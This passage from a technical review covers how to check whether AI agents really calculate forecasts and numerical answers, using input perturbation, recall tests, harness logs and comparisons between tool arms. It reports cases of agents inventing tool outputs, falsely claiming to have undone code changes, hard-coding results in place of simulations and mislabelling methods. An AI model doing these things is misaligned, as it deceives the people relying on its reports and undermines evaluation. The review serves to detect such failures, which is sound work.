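| Llama 3 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 | 1.000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.888 | 0.883 | 0.948 |
| Linear model | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.711 |

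On real data, random noise raised Llama 3 8B's error by 43% and GPT-4's by only 5%, while Llama 2 7B's error fell slightly. Xu and colleagues also report conflicting results in the literature, with noise improving accuracy in one study and sharply reducing it in another. They think the differences probably come from how each system represents its numbers as text. Park and colleagues also suspect that tokens are the cause, since a tiny numerical change can alter many digits. Smoothing the data first helped in some cases and hurt in others.

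None of these models is current, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about today's agents. The test is still worth running, but a stable answer isn't enough to show that the agent calculated it. A persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, also stays the same when noise is added to the earlier values.

### Shortcuts that respond to the input

An agent can pass many of the tests by copying a whole cycle. In the series 5, 9, 1, 5, 9, 1, the copied forecast rises by 100 if every value rises by 100, triples if every value triples, and changes if the evaluator edits the values the agent copies. Copying is less effective when the series combines a cycle with a trend, as in the table of diagnostic series. Zhang and Gilpin recommend their copying rule as a baseline to help researchers design benchmarks that simple repetition cannot solve.

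In *HEARTS* (2026), a benchmark of health data, language models that had to forecast or fill gaps in a series most often fitted a polynomial curve, drew a straight line or copied an earlier segment. For example, they copied segments of heart recordings and replaced irregular glucose readings with a smooth curve. The paper describes all three methods as shortcuts that replace deeper analysis. But fitting a polynomial is a calculation, even if it's a poor choice for glucose, so these failures are partly due to choosing the wrong method.

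Extending a trend is harder to classify. An agent that does this responds correctly when the history is reversed, rescaled or shuffled, but it fails on the cooling drink, where the steps visibly shrink. When a series turns without warning, though, the data before the turn may support extending the trend.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested language models on such series. They simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. The models saw 60 unlabelled numbers from the rising phase and forecast up to 210 steps ahead, giving five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. A second set of series grew linearly before a similar drop. The researchers also asked the models about the future of civilisations in simulated strategy games, for example how large a treasury would be.

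They scored the forecasts in two ways. The Brier score, for yes-or-no questions, is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up this penalty over every possible threshold, so it depends on how far off a forecast is. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error. If the outcome is 120 cases, forecasts of 150 and 15,000 both get a perfect Brier score on whether there will be more than 100 cases, but their CRPS values are 30 and 14,880.

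The table gives the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its forecasting performance. A positive value means that more capable models forecast better.

| Series | Score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | CRPS | −0.62 |
| Linear growth, then a drop | CRPS | +0.61 |
| Strategy game, quantities that can fall | CRPS | −0.51 |
| Strategy game, the same forecasts | Brier | +0.50 |

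In the strategy games, the more capable models therefore did better than the less capable ones under one score and worse under the other, even though the forecasts were the same. The more capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow the growth, which gave them much worse CRPS scores when growth stopped. One of the paper's appendices describes the result for linear growth as null, which conflicts with the +0.61 in the main text. Either way, more capable models did not do worse on the linear series.

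The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose these cases because the trend had broken, so the cases cannot show how often the problem occurs. The measles data are better evidence of its frequency because they cover 1,339 seasons in US states that were not selected for severity. In those data, the correlation under CRPS was −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no such reversal.

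These results are weak evidence that the more capable models failed to calculate. Sixty rising numbers contain no sign of a coming intervention, and the models that extended the curve most aggressively may have followed the input most closely. A better forecaster would still have allowed for a turn. Given a series from Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices but followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times the eventual outcome. The evaluator should therefore use series with visible turns to test for calculation, and score sudden turns separately as a test of judgement about risk.

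### Recall of published data

Accurate forecasts of published series may come from memory. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that for the period before its October 2023 knowledge cutoff, GPT-4o could state the exact level of the S&P 500 on some dates and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point.

Telling the model to ignore what it knew did not stop it from using that knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter, and told it to use nothing from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for quarters between then and its knowledge cutoff, but only 40% for quarters after the cutoff. Fewer than ten quarters had passed since the cutoff when the paper appeared, so the 40% is imprecise, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

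Removing names and dates may not be enough either. GPT-4o identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft earnings call it was given, even though the transcripts had no names, numbers, places or dates. A transcript contains far more clues than 50 standardised share prices, so this doesn't show that a model could recognise the series in the NASDAQ case.

Recall can also be approximate. Crane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 to give past values of economic growth using only data available at the time. Its errors correlated with how far growth in the following quarter departed from professional forecasts. Those surprises were hard to predict, so the model most likely blended past and later values. An evaluator who looks only for exact matches with the record would miss this kind of recall.

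Eliseev and Seleznev test for outside knowledge by changing only the current date given in a prompt. One version sets the date as May 2005 and gives a US central bank interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. The model has to forecast the interest rate a year ahead without using any knowledge from after May 2002, apart from those figures. The second version keeps the same figures and cutoff but changes the current date to February 2030. If the model uses only what the prompt allows, the two sets of forecasts should match.

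They repeated this for 80 starting dates and three variables, with 100 runs of each prompt. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed for every variable. The figures for November 2008 and May 2021 were similar, with high inflation, low growth and low interest rates. Compared with their forecasts under the fake date, the models forecast lower growth when given the real date in 2008 and higher growth when given the real date in 2021. Both differences match the actual economy, which was in recession in 2008 and recovering in 2021.

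DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often read like sound reasoning from the figures alone. They became doubtful only when compared with its explanations for 2030, which expressed more concern about inflation even though the figures were the same.

A failed test does not prove that a model recalled the outcome. Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of the answers and found references to events between the cutoff and the forecast date, such as stress in the financial system, but very few to anything later. A forecaster working in November 2008 would have known about that stress. Some models may also respond to dates for no good reason. When the researchers changed only the future date, the forecasts usually differed much less than between real and fake dates, although Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month. A model can also pass the test if it uses forbidden knowledge equally in both versions.

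Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that when a model has seen the outcome in training, its forecasts alone are not enough to tell skill from memory. An invented series avoids this problem because it has no outcome to remember. Altering a real history, for instance by reversing its last year, can also expose recall. But an agent might calculate on unfamiliar series and use recall on familiar ones, so good results on invented data don't justify trusting its accuracy on historical data. Testing that accuracy requires outcomes from after the model's training.

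An evaluator with access to a model's internals can also change them directly. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, found that strengthening internal features linked to awareness of time substantially reduced the use of later knowledge. Changing the features that seemed to represent later knowledge itself had no effect, so a feature that accompanies recall may not cause it.

### Shuffling and removal in trained forecasters

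Researchers shuffled inputs in an earlier dispute about forecasting models built on language models. These models convert stretches of a series into vectors, pass them through a language model's layers and use a trained output layer to produce the forecast, whereas a prompted agent writes its numbers as text. Researchers can remove the language model and train the remaining parts to forecast without it.

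In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three popular systems on 13 datasets. The forecasts were usually as good or better when they removed the language model or replaced it with a small, simple component. They also shuffled the input to find out whether the language models helped the systems use the order of the data. The table shows how much a full shuffle raised the error with and without the language model.

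| System | Transformer data, with | Transformer data, removed | Influenza data, with | Influenza data, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 51.8% | 56.0% | 99.0% | 76.5% |
| OneFitsAll | 62.1% | 58.6% | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| CALF | 50.5% | 56.2% | 113.0% | 118.0% |

The transformer data are hourly readings from electricity transformers. Shuffling made every version less accurate, so all of them used the order of the data in some way. Tan and colleagues conclude that the language models added no special ability to use that order. The transformer results support this, but on the influenza data, two of the three systems lost clearly more accuracy with the language model than without it. A full shuffle also changes which values come last. When the researchers shuffled only the first half of the transformer data, the error rose by less than 10% in all three complete systems.

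Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, reply that such tests were too small. They trained systems built on the language model GPT-2 on 55 datasets at once, then tested them on 10 of these and on seven new ones. They compared versions using GPT-2 with its normal training, GPT-2 with random starting values, and no language model. The normally trained version was best in 71% of the tests. It helped most when the character of the data changed over time. On one such dataset, from NASDAQ, removing the language model from one design raised the squared error from 0.735 to 1.854.

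The earlier negative findings are partly compatible with those of Qiu and colleagues, who say their results overturn them. The normally trained language model was not the best choice in nearly a third of their own tests. The design that did so well on the NASDAQ data was more accurate without a language model on the hourly transformer data.

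## Checking that the calculation was run

Changing the input shows how an agent's answers change, but not how the agent produced them. If the agent can run code, the evaluator can also examine the program, its input and its output.

Suppose an agent has to extend the series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 by three steps. It replies that it fitted a straight line in Python and got 20, 22, 24. A fitted line does give these values, but the agent could have written the same reply without running anything. An evaluator can check it in six steps:

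1. Take the record of the run from the harness, not from the agent's reply.
2. Confirm that the call ran and returned a result.
3. Find each submitted number in the output of a call.
4. Run the same code again in a clean environment.
5. Run it on new inputs.
6. Read it for constants that the agent typed in by hand.

Each step can expose a problem that the earlier ones miss.

| What the agent did | What reveals it |
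|---|---|
| Ran no code | The harness log contains no call |
| Ran a program that crashed, then wrote 20, 22, 24 itself | The call returned an error |
| Got 20, 22, 24 from its program but submitted 18, 18, 18 | No output contains the submitted numbers |
| Loaded 20, 22, 24 from a file left over from an earlier session | The program fails in a clean environment |
| Added 2 at each step, with the 2 typed in | On 26, 24, 22, 20, 18, the program returns 20, 22, 24 instead of 16, 14, 12 |
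| Stored the answer for this series and fitted a line to all others | The stored answer is visible in the code |

The record has to come from the harness because agents sometimes report tool output that doesn't exist. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway. When the developer objected, it said it had undone the change and that a file comparison showed no differences, but the changes were still there. Running the comparison again would have exposed this. The case is one of 547 that the researchers confirmed among problems reported by users of coding tools, so it shows that false reports occur in ordinary work, but not how often.

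Even an accurate report leaves out most of what happened. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), the agents' reports averaged about 10,000 characters per task, less than 2% of the length of the full record. For both models tested, a reader with the full record could learn more about the state of the work than a reader with only the report.

Tracing numbers to outputs takes some judgement, because a correct answer may round an output, convert its units or average several outputs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested an automatic check that withheld any answer containing a number absent from every tool output. The check withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers. In a run without the check, the model got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks, so the check was withholding mostly good answers. This happened partly because it treated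 list numbering and parts of dates as results. A number like "20" can also appear in a long output by accident, so finding it there is much weaker evidence than finding "20.3717".

Re-running the code shows whether it produces the output by itself. In a long session, a program may depend on a variable from an earlier call or on a file that the agent edited by hand. The evaluator should restore the original input files and software versions, and fix the random seed if the program uses one. Gurram repeated 10,396 logged calls to simulated tools and got the recorded output every time, apart from dates that depended on when the call was made. Gurram left out calls to a simulated calendar because its contents depended on what other sessions were doing.

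### Results that no program produced

A fabricated execution is a model's report of a calculation it never ran or a tool result that no tool produced. It is easiest to identify when the model had no tools. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied public chat logs from 2023 and 2024. The assistant in these logs ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and could not execute code, so it must have invented any program output it reported.

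One user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The assistant wrote a search program, followed by an "Output" block with two solutions: 30, 105, 248, 6 and 248, 101, 26, 14. Both sets add up to 389, so a grader who checked only the sums would have accepted them, but 6 and 14 were not in the user's list.

Another user asked for the number of parameters in a neural network. The assistant answered 7,155,072 and supplied a script for counting them. The user ran the script, got 6,565,536 and asked why the two differed. The assistant replied that manual calculations are prone to error.

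O'Brien and colleagues found that the assistant said it lacked some ability in 35.7% of 84 conversations in which users asked it to run code. They did not count fabrications. The rest cannot all be fabrications, because the assistant often gave a plausible answer without saying how it had reached it.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric and environmental science. In the main test, the model had to return a Python function with every given quantity as a parameter. The harness ignored any results in the surrounding text, ran the function, and checked that its output was within 5% of the reference answer.

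The researchers tested nine models in 16 configurations, running most models both with and without reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Two models specialised in climate, ClimateGPT-13B and ClimateGPT-70B, scored at most 3.1%.

The harness ran each function only after the model had finished its response, so any function output reported in the response could not have come from a real run. Ran and colleagues searched the responses of eight configurations for such reports, both in this test and in one where the models solved the problems without code. The search flagged 26 responses, and two experts confirmed ten as fabricated. Eight came from the ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. The search relied on particular wording and skipped the models' reasoning, so ten is a minimum. None were found in the frontier models, but the search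 could have missed some.

The table compares the reported result with that of the model's own program in three cases.

| Case | Reported | Model's own program | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateGPT-70B, with an invented grading session | 1,500,000 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | Correct |
| ClimateGPT-70B, with two invented test sessions | 0.05 | 0.2333 | 1.29 | Wrong |
| A model in an earlier benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench | 3.87 | About 4.63 | 3.87 | Correct |

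In the first case, the program was correct, but the number in the report was off by eleven orders of magnitude. The answer earned credit only because the harness graded the program instead of the reported number.

In a more worrying case from AtmosSci-Bench, a model had to calculate how fast water soaks into soil. It said it had run a program that returned the right value, but the model had not run the program, which contained a reversed formula. The grader gave it full marks because the question was multiple-choice and the model picked the right option. The values it reported matched that option, and it may have taken them from there.

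Hiding the answer options prevents a model from choosing the right one without calculating the right value. Ran and colleagues gave models 670 AtmosSci-Bench problems with and without the options. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option in 94.5% of them, but its programs returned the right value in only 60.0%. Some of the answer keys were faulty, which lowered the programs' scores more than the multiple-choice scores. Across the models, a gap of 12 to 27 percentage points remained after the researchers removed the problems with faulty keys and corrected for lucky guesses. Models often calculated a wrong value and then chose the nearest option.

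### How the harness affects fabrication

Gurram found far more fabrication when testing 13 models with simulated tools for weather, calendars and medical records. Under a fixed rule, a run counted as fabricated if the agent had received no tool output but reported a result that could only have come from a tool. The rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge identified.

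Most of the fabrications arose in the same way:

1. The model wrote a tool call, for example for the weather in London.
2. It did not stop there to wait for the result, but went on to write a final answer with a temperature in it.
3. The harness found the final answer and ended the episode.
4. The tool call never ran.

In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model executed no tool call, the model wrote a call and a final answer in the same response. It invented the temperature, which was possible because the harness did not stop generation after the call. If the harness had stopped it there, the tool would have returned a temperature before the model wrote its answer.

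The fabrication rate is therefore the product of two shares:

Fabrication rate = share of runs without a tool call × share of those runs in which the model reports a result anyway.

The table shows both shares for six of the models. They use the judge's labels, which people have not yet checked.

| Model | No tool call | Invented result when there was no call | Fabrication rate, judge | Fabrication rate, fixed rule |
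|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 95% | 69% | 65.5% | 38.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 77% | 48.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39% | 67% | 26.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 24% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 86% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | No such runs | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 invented results at similar rates. GPT-4o-mini often failed to get a call executed but usually didn't invent a result when that happened, whereas DeepSeek-V3 nearly always got its call executed but usually invented a result when it didn't. A harness that ran every call would bring both rates to zero, while one that often failed to run calls would give DeepSeek-V3 a much higher rate than GPT-4o-mini.

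Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, an interface that returns tool calls separately from the model's text. If it still invented a result in 67% of the runs without a call, its fabrication rate would fall from 26% to about 4% with native function calling. This estimate is rough because the 67% might change too, but it shows why a fabrication rate means little without a description of the harness. The models are also no longer current, so their rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

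A grader who sees only the answers can miss fabricated results. Gurram scored the same 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash with two programs. The model got 63.4% when the program looked for words from the task description in the answer, but 5.6% when the program checked the executed calls and compared the reported values with the correct tool output. In eight runs from a separate sample of 100 across several models, most of the human reviewers accepted plausible results even though the agent had executed no tool. The reviewers could judge the results only against a task description, which did not contain the right answer.

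### Calls that ran on the wrong data

A successful call can return the wrong data or only part of the right data. Suppose a task asks for the mean of a year of hourly electricity readings, which is 8,760 readings, but the tool has a page limit and returns only the first 1,000. The agent calculates their mean correctly. The log shows a successful call, the call's output contains the submitted number, and a re-run gives the same result. But the mean covers only January and the first part of February. To notice this, the evaluator has to compare the number of rows returned with the number the task requires.

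Researchers test for this by deliberately introducing faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes faults that an agent can read, such as a timeout message, from faults that it has to infer. One fault of the second kind changes a returned value but keeps its type, for example by replacing one number with another, so the result still passes a format check. Such a test also has to record whether each fault occurred. Two kinds of fault that targeted a particular tool occurred in only 71% and 74% of trials, because the agent didn't always call that tool.

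The best agents completed most of the analyses in *BioAgent Bench*, a set of ten data-analysis tasks from biology. But agents often failed to notice when the researchers corrupted the input files or added misleading data.

Gurram altered the tool calls instead of the data. After a model wrote its first call, the harness changed one argument, for example from London to Manchester, and returned the weather for Manchester. Each altered run was paired with a normal run of the same task. Among pairs in which the altered run's calls executed without errors, the error rate was 26.3% in the normal runs and 71.0% in the altered runs. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong city and repeat the call.

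It is safer to compare the arguments of the executed call with the request as well as looking for the reported temperature in the log. An evaluator who only looked for the temperature would find it and conclude that the answer was sound. The list of expected calls also needs checking. In Gurram's benchmark, the stored list contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, so the right calls had to be derived from the questions.

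### Programs that skip the calculation

An agent can run a lot of code without doing the required calculation. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to reproduce results from 30 published physics papers. The agents read each paper, wrote and ran their own code, and saved the results as tables in a specified format. The instructions prohibited hard-coded results.

In several tasks, an agent wrote a plausible simulation but ran into errors, slow code or calculations that did not converge. Without finding the cause, it filled the required files with fixed numbers or with values from a simplified formula or fitted curve.

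One task required a simulation of interacting quantum particles that improves its solution by sweeping back and forth through the system. The agent wrote most of the components, but its sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that produced the results didn't use the simulation. They calculated exponential curves from decay constants that the agent had typed in, and in several figures the values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

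An evaluator could have followed the first four steps of the procedure without finding this problem. The scripts ran, the submitted values were in their output, and a re-run would have produced the same files. Changing a physical setting of the system would have revealed the problem, because the curves would have stayed the same. The evaluator could also replace the simulation with one that returns only zeros. If the output files don't change, they don't depend on the simulation.

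Qiu, Deng and colleagues suggest that agents gradually forget the ban on hard-coded results during long tasks. That is plausible, but an agent might also remember the ban and break it when nothing else works. The paper doesn't report how often agents fabricated results, and the rate can't be worked out from its scores. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for producing the required files and 21% for data accuracy, but many of the inaccurate results came from real calculations that contained mistakes.

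In one task, a missing factor of *i*, the imaginary unit, turned a whole table of results into "not a number". In another, the agent solved a simplified equation for the atomic nucleus instead of the full set the paper used, and some of its energies were off by 6 to 14 MeV, when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV. *Plausible but Wrong*, a study of agents in astrophysics, also reports physically inconsistent results, even though the agent gave no sign of a problem. A log can show that these calculations took place, but finding the mistakes requires a reference result or someone who knows the method.

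An evaluator checking code for typed-in constants also needs some knowledge of the task. A program for a falling object may properly contain 9.81 for gravity. An agent may also fit a line in one call and copy the slope into its next program, and the evaluator can then find the slope in the earlier output. A slope that appears in neither the task nor any earlier output needs an explanation.

An evaluator could automate part of this reading by searching an agent's programs for answers typed in as constants and by changing the inputs to find any that a program ignores. Ran and colleagues checked the reference programs for their benchmark this way.

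One of their problems, for example, asks for three properties of the wind at 80° north on a spherical Earth, including its divergence, which measures how strongly air is spreading out. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning wrote a function that took the latitude and the Earth's radius as parameters but never used them. The function treated the Earth as flat and returned a divergence of 0, while the correct value was −17.8. At 10° north, the correct value would be about −0.6, but the function would still return 0. In all, 12 of 27 runs gave the flat-Earth values.

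A correct program can ignore an input, because some problems include irrelevant information. For example, the time an object takes to fall in a vacuum doesn't depend on its mass, so a correct program would ignore a mass given in the task. Before counting an ignored input against the agent, the evaluator should confirm that changing it changes the reference answer.

### Written reasoning as evidence

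A model's written reasoning is most useful when it describes a shortcut, as in the NASDAQ case, where the agent reported choosing a conservative continuation. The evaluator then has a specific rule to test on new inputs.

A description of a sound method is weaker evidence, because the model may have used a different one. In one problem from Ran and colleagues' benchmark, models had to use the Turner coefficients for the spread of a chimney's plume to calculate how far downwind people can smell the emissions. In 23 responses, the models used the Briggs equations instead, labelling them as Turner's in 21 of these. Most of the 23 gave about 0.47 km, while the reference answer is 0.54 km. GPT-5.5 with reasoning was among the models that made this substitution.

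Ran and colleagues describe this as misreporting that makes an answer look compliant, but the models may simply have confused two sets of coefficients that serve the same purpose. In either case, an evaluator would have had to read the equations to notice the substitution, because the models gave the wrong name for the method they used.

Comments in code can mislead in the same way. A problem about rising air gave the average heat flux through a layer and stated that the flux fell steadily from its surface value to zero at the top. The surface flux was therefore twice the average. GPT-5.5 wrote a comment correctly labelling the given number as a layer average, but then used it in a formula that needed the surface value. The program returned 2.80 m/s instead of 3.53 m/s.

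Sometimes a model's reasoning mentions a calculation but doesn't include it. Ran and colleagues point to an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4o had to find a numerical method's order of accuracy, which measures how quickly the error shrinks as the grid becomes finer. The model wrote that it had expanded the terms in a Taylor series and collected the errors, but the only argument it showed was that a method using more grid points should be more accurate, and its answer was wrong.

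If the model writes out its steps, the evaluator can check them. For the mean of 4, 9, 7, 5 and 10, the model might write "the sum is 35, and 35 divided by 5 is 7". Both steps are right and lead to the answer, but the model could still have arrived at 7 first and written the steps to fit.

With some models, the evaluator can supply the beginning of a response, which allows a stronger test. The evaluator changes the sum in the working from 35 to 45 and lets the model continue. If it answers 9, the answer depends on the written sum. If it still answers 7, the answer may not depend on the written sum, or the model may have noticed the error and corrected it, and the text that follows may show which. This test isn't possible when a provider returns only a summary of the reasoning.

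Asking the model afterwards how it got the answer adds little. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report finding that OpenAI's o3 often fabricates actions it claims to have taken for users and "elaborately justifies the fabrications when confronted by the user".

### Answers without a tool call

A model that made no tool call may still have calculated the answer, either internally or in its written working. O'Brien and colleagues expect a model without tools to give correct answers for simple sums and short programs. In Ran and colleagues' study, models that could write code solved nearly as many problems without it.

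A model can falsely claim to have run code and still have done most of the calculation. In one response, Qwen-3.6-27B listed nine outputs and wrote that its code had produced them. When the harness later ran the code, the real output differed from the listed values starting at the seventh digit. The model had not run the program, but it is hard to see how it could have matched the first six digits without calculating. The evaluator should record the false claim as a fabrication and judge the calculation separately.

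This applies only when the prompt contains everything the calculation needs. A model can't use arithmetic to find the current temperature in London or the contents of a patient's record. In Gurram's benchmark, for example, the weather tool generated its values at random, so any temperature a model reported without calling the tool was a guess.

The evaluator also has to be sure that the log is complete. For 12,673 of the 33,583 runs that Gurram scored, only the final answer and the number of steps survived. The evaluator can't tell from the missing record of a call in those runs whether the agent made one.

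## Comparing agents with and without tools

A log can show that an agent ran a program, but not whether the program improved the answer. The agent might have reached the same numbers, or better ones, without it. To find out, an evaluator has to run the same tasks with and without the tool and compare the scores.

### Five versions of one system

Each version in such a comparison is called an arm. For forecasting, five arms can separate most of the possible causes of an improvement. The table gives invented average errors for two test sets.

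| Arm | Test set A | Test set B |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 10 | 10 |
| Language model alone | 9 | 9 |
| Language model with code | 7 | 7 |
| Specialised forecaster alone | 6 | 8 |
| Language model with the forecaster | 6 | 6 |

In both test sets, connecting the language model to the forecaster cuts its error from 9 to 6. In set A, the forecaster alone has an error of 6, so the language model may have only passed on its output. In set B, the forecaster alone has an error of 8, so the language model must have improved on its output, perhaps by using information in the prompt that the forecaster does not take as input. Readers can distinguish these cases only if a study also reports the forecaster's error when used alone.

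| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Model alone and persistence | Whether the model beats the simplest shortcut |
| Model with code and model alone | The effect of being able to run programs |
| Forecaster alone and persistence | Whether the forecaster is useful on these series |
| Model with forecaster and model alone | The effect of the forecaster together with its connection to the model |
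| Model with forecaster and forecaster alone | What the language model adds or spoils |
| Model with forecaster and model with code | Whether the specialised model beats programs the agent writes itself |

Testing an agent that has both code and a forecaster requires a sixth arm. Suppose this agent's error in set A is 5.5. Code then lowers the error by 2 when the model has no other tool, but by only 0.5 when it already has the forecaster, so the contribution of code depends on whether the model also has the forecaster.

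Every arm needs the same tasks and data. The arms with a language model also need the same model, number of retries, and limits on tokens and time. An agent with tools usually gets several turns in which it can notice a mistake, so the model without tools should get as many turns to check its work. Otherwise, some of the apparent effect of the tools may come from the extra turns.

An agent may not use a tool it has, so an evaluator should record how often the agent calls the tool. The evaluator should still include runs without a call in the average, because dropping them would leave only the tasks on which the agent chose to use the tool, and those may be easier or harder than the rest.

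### What EywaBench can attribute to computation

EywaBench, the source of the NASDAQ case, has 200 tasks: 78 in natural language, 82 on time series and 40 on tables. Li and colleagues compared gpt-5-nano alone with gpt-5-nano connected to a specialised model. They used Chronos for time series and TabPFN, a model pretrained to predict missing values, for tables. With the specialised model, average utility rose from 0.6154 to 0.6558, and tokens per task fell from 4,469 to 3,137.

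These are two of the five arms. The main results and appendices don't include the other three, which are persistence, gpt-5-nano with code, and the specialised models alone. The result is evidence that access to Chronos and TabPFN helped gpt-5-nano on this benchmark. It doesn't show whether gpt-5-nano improved their output or made it worse, or whether a few lines of Python would have helped as much.

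Li and colleagues say they did not use Chronos directly in the NASDAQ case because it cannot read the instructions, find the series in the prompt or format the answer. Those limits are a good reason to put a language model in the finished product, but for an evaluation, a short script could extract the series and format the forecast.

The results also don't separate the three kinds of task. If tools had no effect on the natural-language tasks, the 122 numerical tasks gained 0.066 on average. The scores by field don't clearly support the idea that only numerical tasks gained. Utility rose by 0.019 in energy, where 20 of the 25 tasks were numerical, and by 0.089 in space science, where 7 of the 15 were. Groups this small can differ by chance, and the overall scores with and without tools might too. If the differences on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of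 the overall gain would be 0.021, about half the gain.

Extra working in text produced about three-quarters of the gain from the tools. Utility reached 0.6460 when several copies of gpt-5-nano debated each answer without specialised models. The debate used 13,216 tokens per task, more than four times as many as the agent with tools. The benefit of the specialised models is therefore clearer in token use than in accuracy.

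The lower token count is consistent with the calculation having moved from the language model to Chronos, but it is weak evidence because repeating the last value also takes few tokens.

The choice of language model mattered more than the tools. With the same specialised models available, gpt-4.1-nano achieved a utility of 0.5680, gpt-5-nano 0.6558 and gpt-5-mini 0.6640. Replacing gpt-4.1-nano with gpt-5-nano raised utility by 0.088, about twice the gain from giving gpt-5-nano the tools. In the paper's tables, gpt-5-nano without tools (0.6154) also beats gpt-4.1-nano with them (0.5680), contrary to a claim in an appendix.

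Li and colleagues report no single-agent score without tools for gpt-4.1-nano or gpt-5-mini, so the gain of 0.04 applies only to gpt-5-nano. A stronger model might gain more or less.

### Code without a forecaster

An agent can match a specialised forecaster by writing its own programs. *GlucoAgent* compares a persistence baseline, several forecasters, and Claude Opus 5, which had access to Python but no pretrained forecaster. The test covers 1,903 starting points from nine people, with forecasts 30 to 120 minutes ahead. The table gives the root-mean-square error in mg/dL, averaged over the four horizons.

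| Data supplied | Persistence | Chronos-2 alone | Claude Opus 5 with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12 hours of glucose | 30.6 | 27.7 | 27.5 |
| Full glucose history | 30.6 | 23.8 | 24.0 |
| Full history, meals, heart rate, activity and health profile | 30.6 | 23.5 | 22.5 |

With only glucose readings, the agent and Chronos-2 were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat persistence. Adding meal and activity records improved the agent's accuracy more than Chronos-2's. For example, the agent could look up how the same person had responded to earlier meals of a similar size.

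The amount of history made a larger difference than the choice between Chronos-2 and the agent. Extending the history from 12 hours to the full record lowered the agent's error by 3.6 and Chronos-2's by 3.9. If an evaluator had given the agent the full record and Chronos-2 only 12 hours, the agent would have appeared far better at forecasting only because it had more data.

These results don't include Claude Opus 5 without Python, so they cannot show how much the code contributed. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and qwen3-next-80b, with and without Python. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about the properties of a time series, such as whether its period changes. In the raw-data version, the numbers were in the prompt and the model had no tools. In the code version, the model could reach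 the numbers only through Python. A combined version put the numbers in the prompt and also gave the model Python.

| Benchmark and model | Raw data | Code | Both | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
| TimeSeriesExam, qwen3-next-80b | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.1% |
| TSFU, gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 29.3% |

Rechtorík and colleagues conclude that access to code consistently improves accuracy, yet qwen3-next-80b did worse with code than with raw data. The code version adds Python but also removes the numbers from the prompt. The combined version only adds Python, so comparing it with raw data is the fairer test of the tool. In that comparison, code improved accuracy in all three cases, by 12.7, 4.6 and 10.0 percentage points.

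Part of the gain came from finishing within the token limit. On TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b hit the limit on 26.8% of its answers with raw data, 4.2% with code, and 8.2% with both. When it hit the limit, it had to answer immediately. The models could not work through hundreds of values by hand within the limit, so a higher limit might have narrowed the gap.

The researchers also used gpt-oss-120b to label how each answer was reached. Its labels matched theirs for 90% of a small sample, but the two people who labelled the sample agreed only moderately with each other, so the percentages that follow are rough. Simple arithmetic, such as comparing the spread of two halves of a series, was the main strategy in 47% of all answers and 28% of those from the code version. The code version did not always use advanced statistics, and the questions did not always need them.

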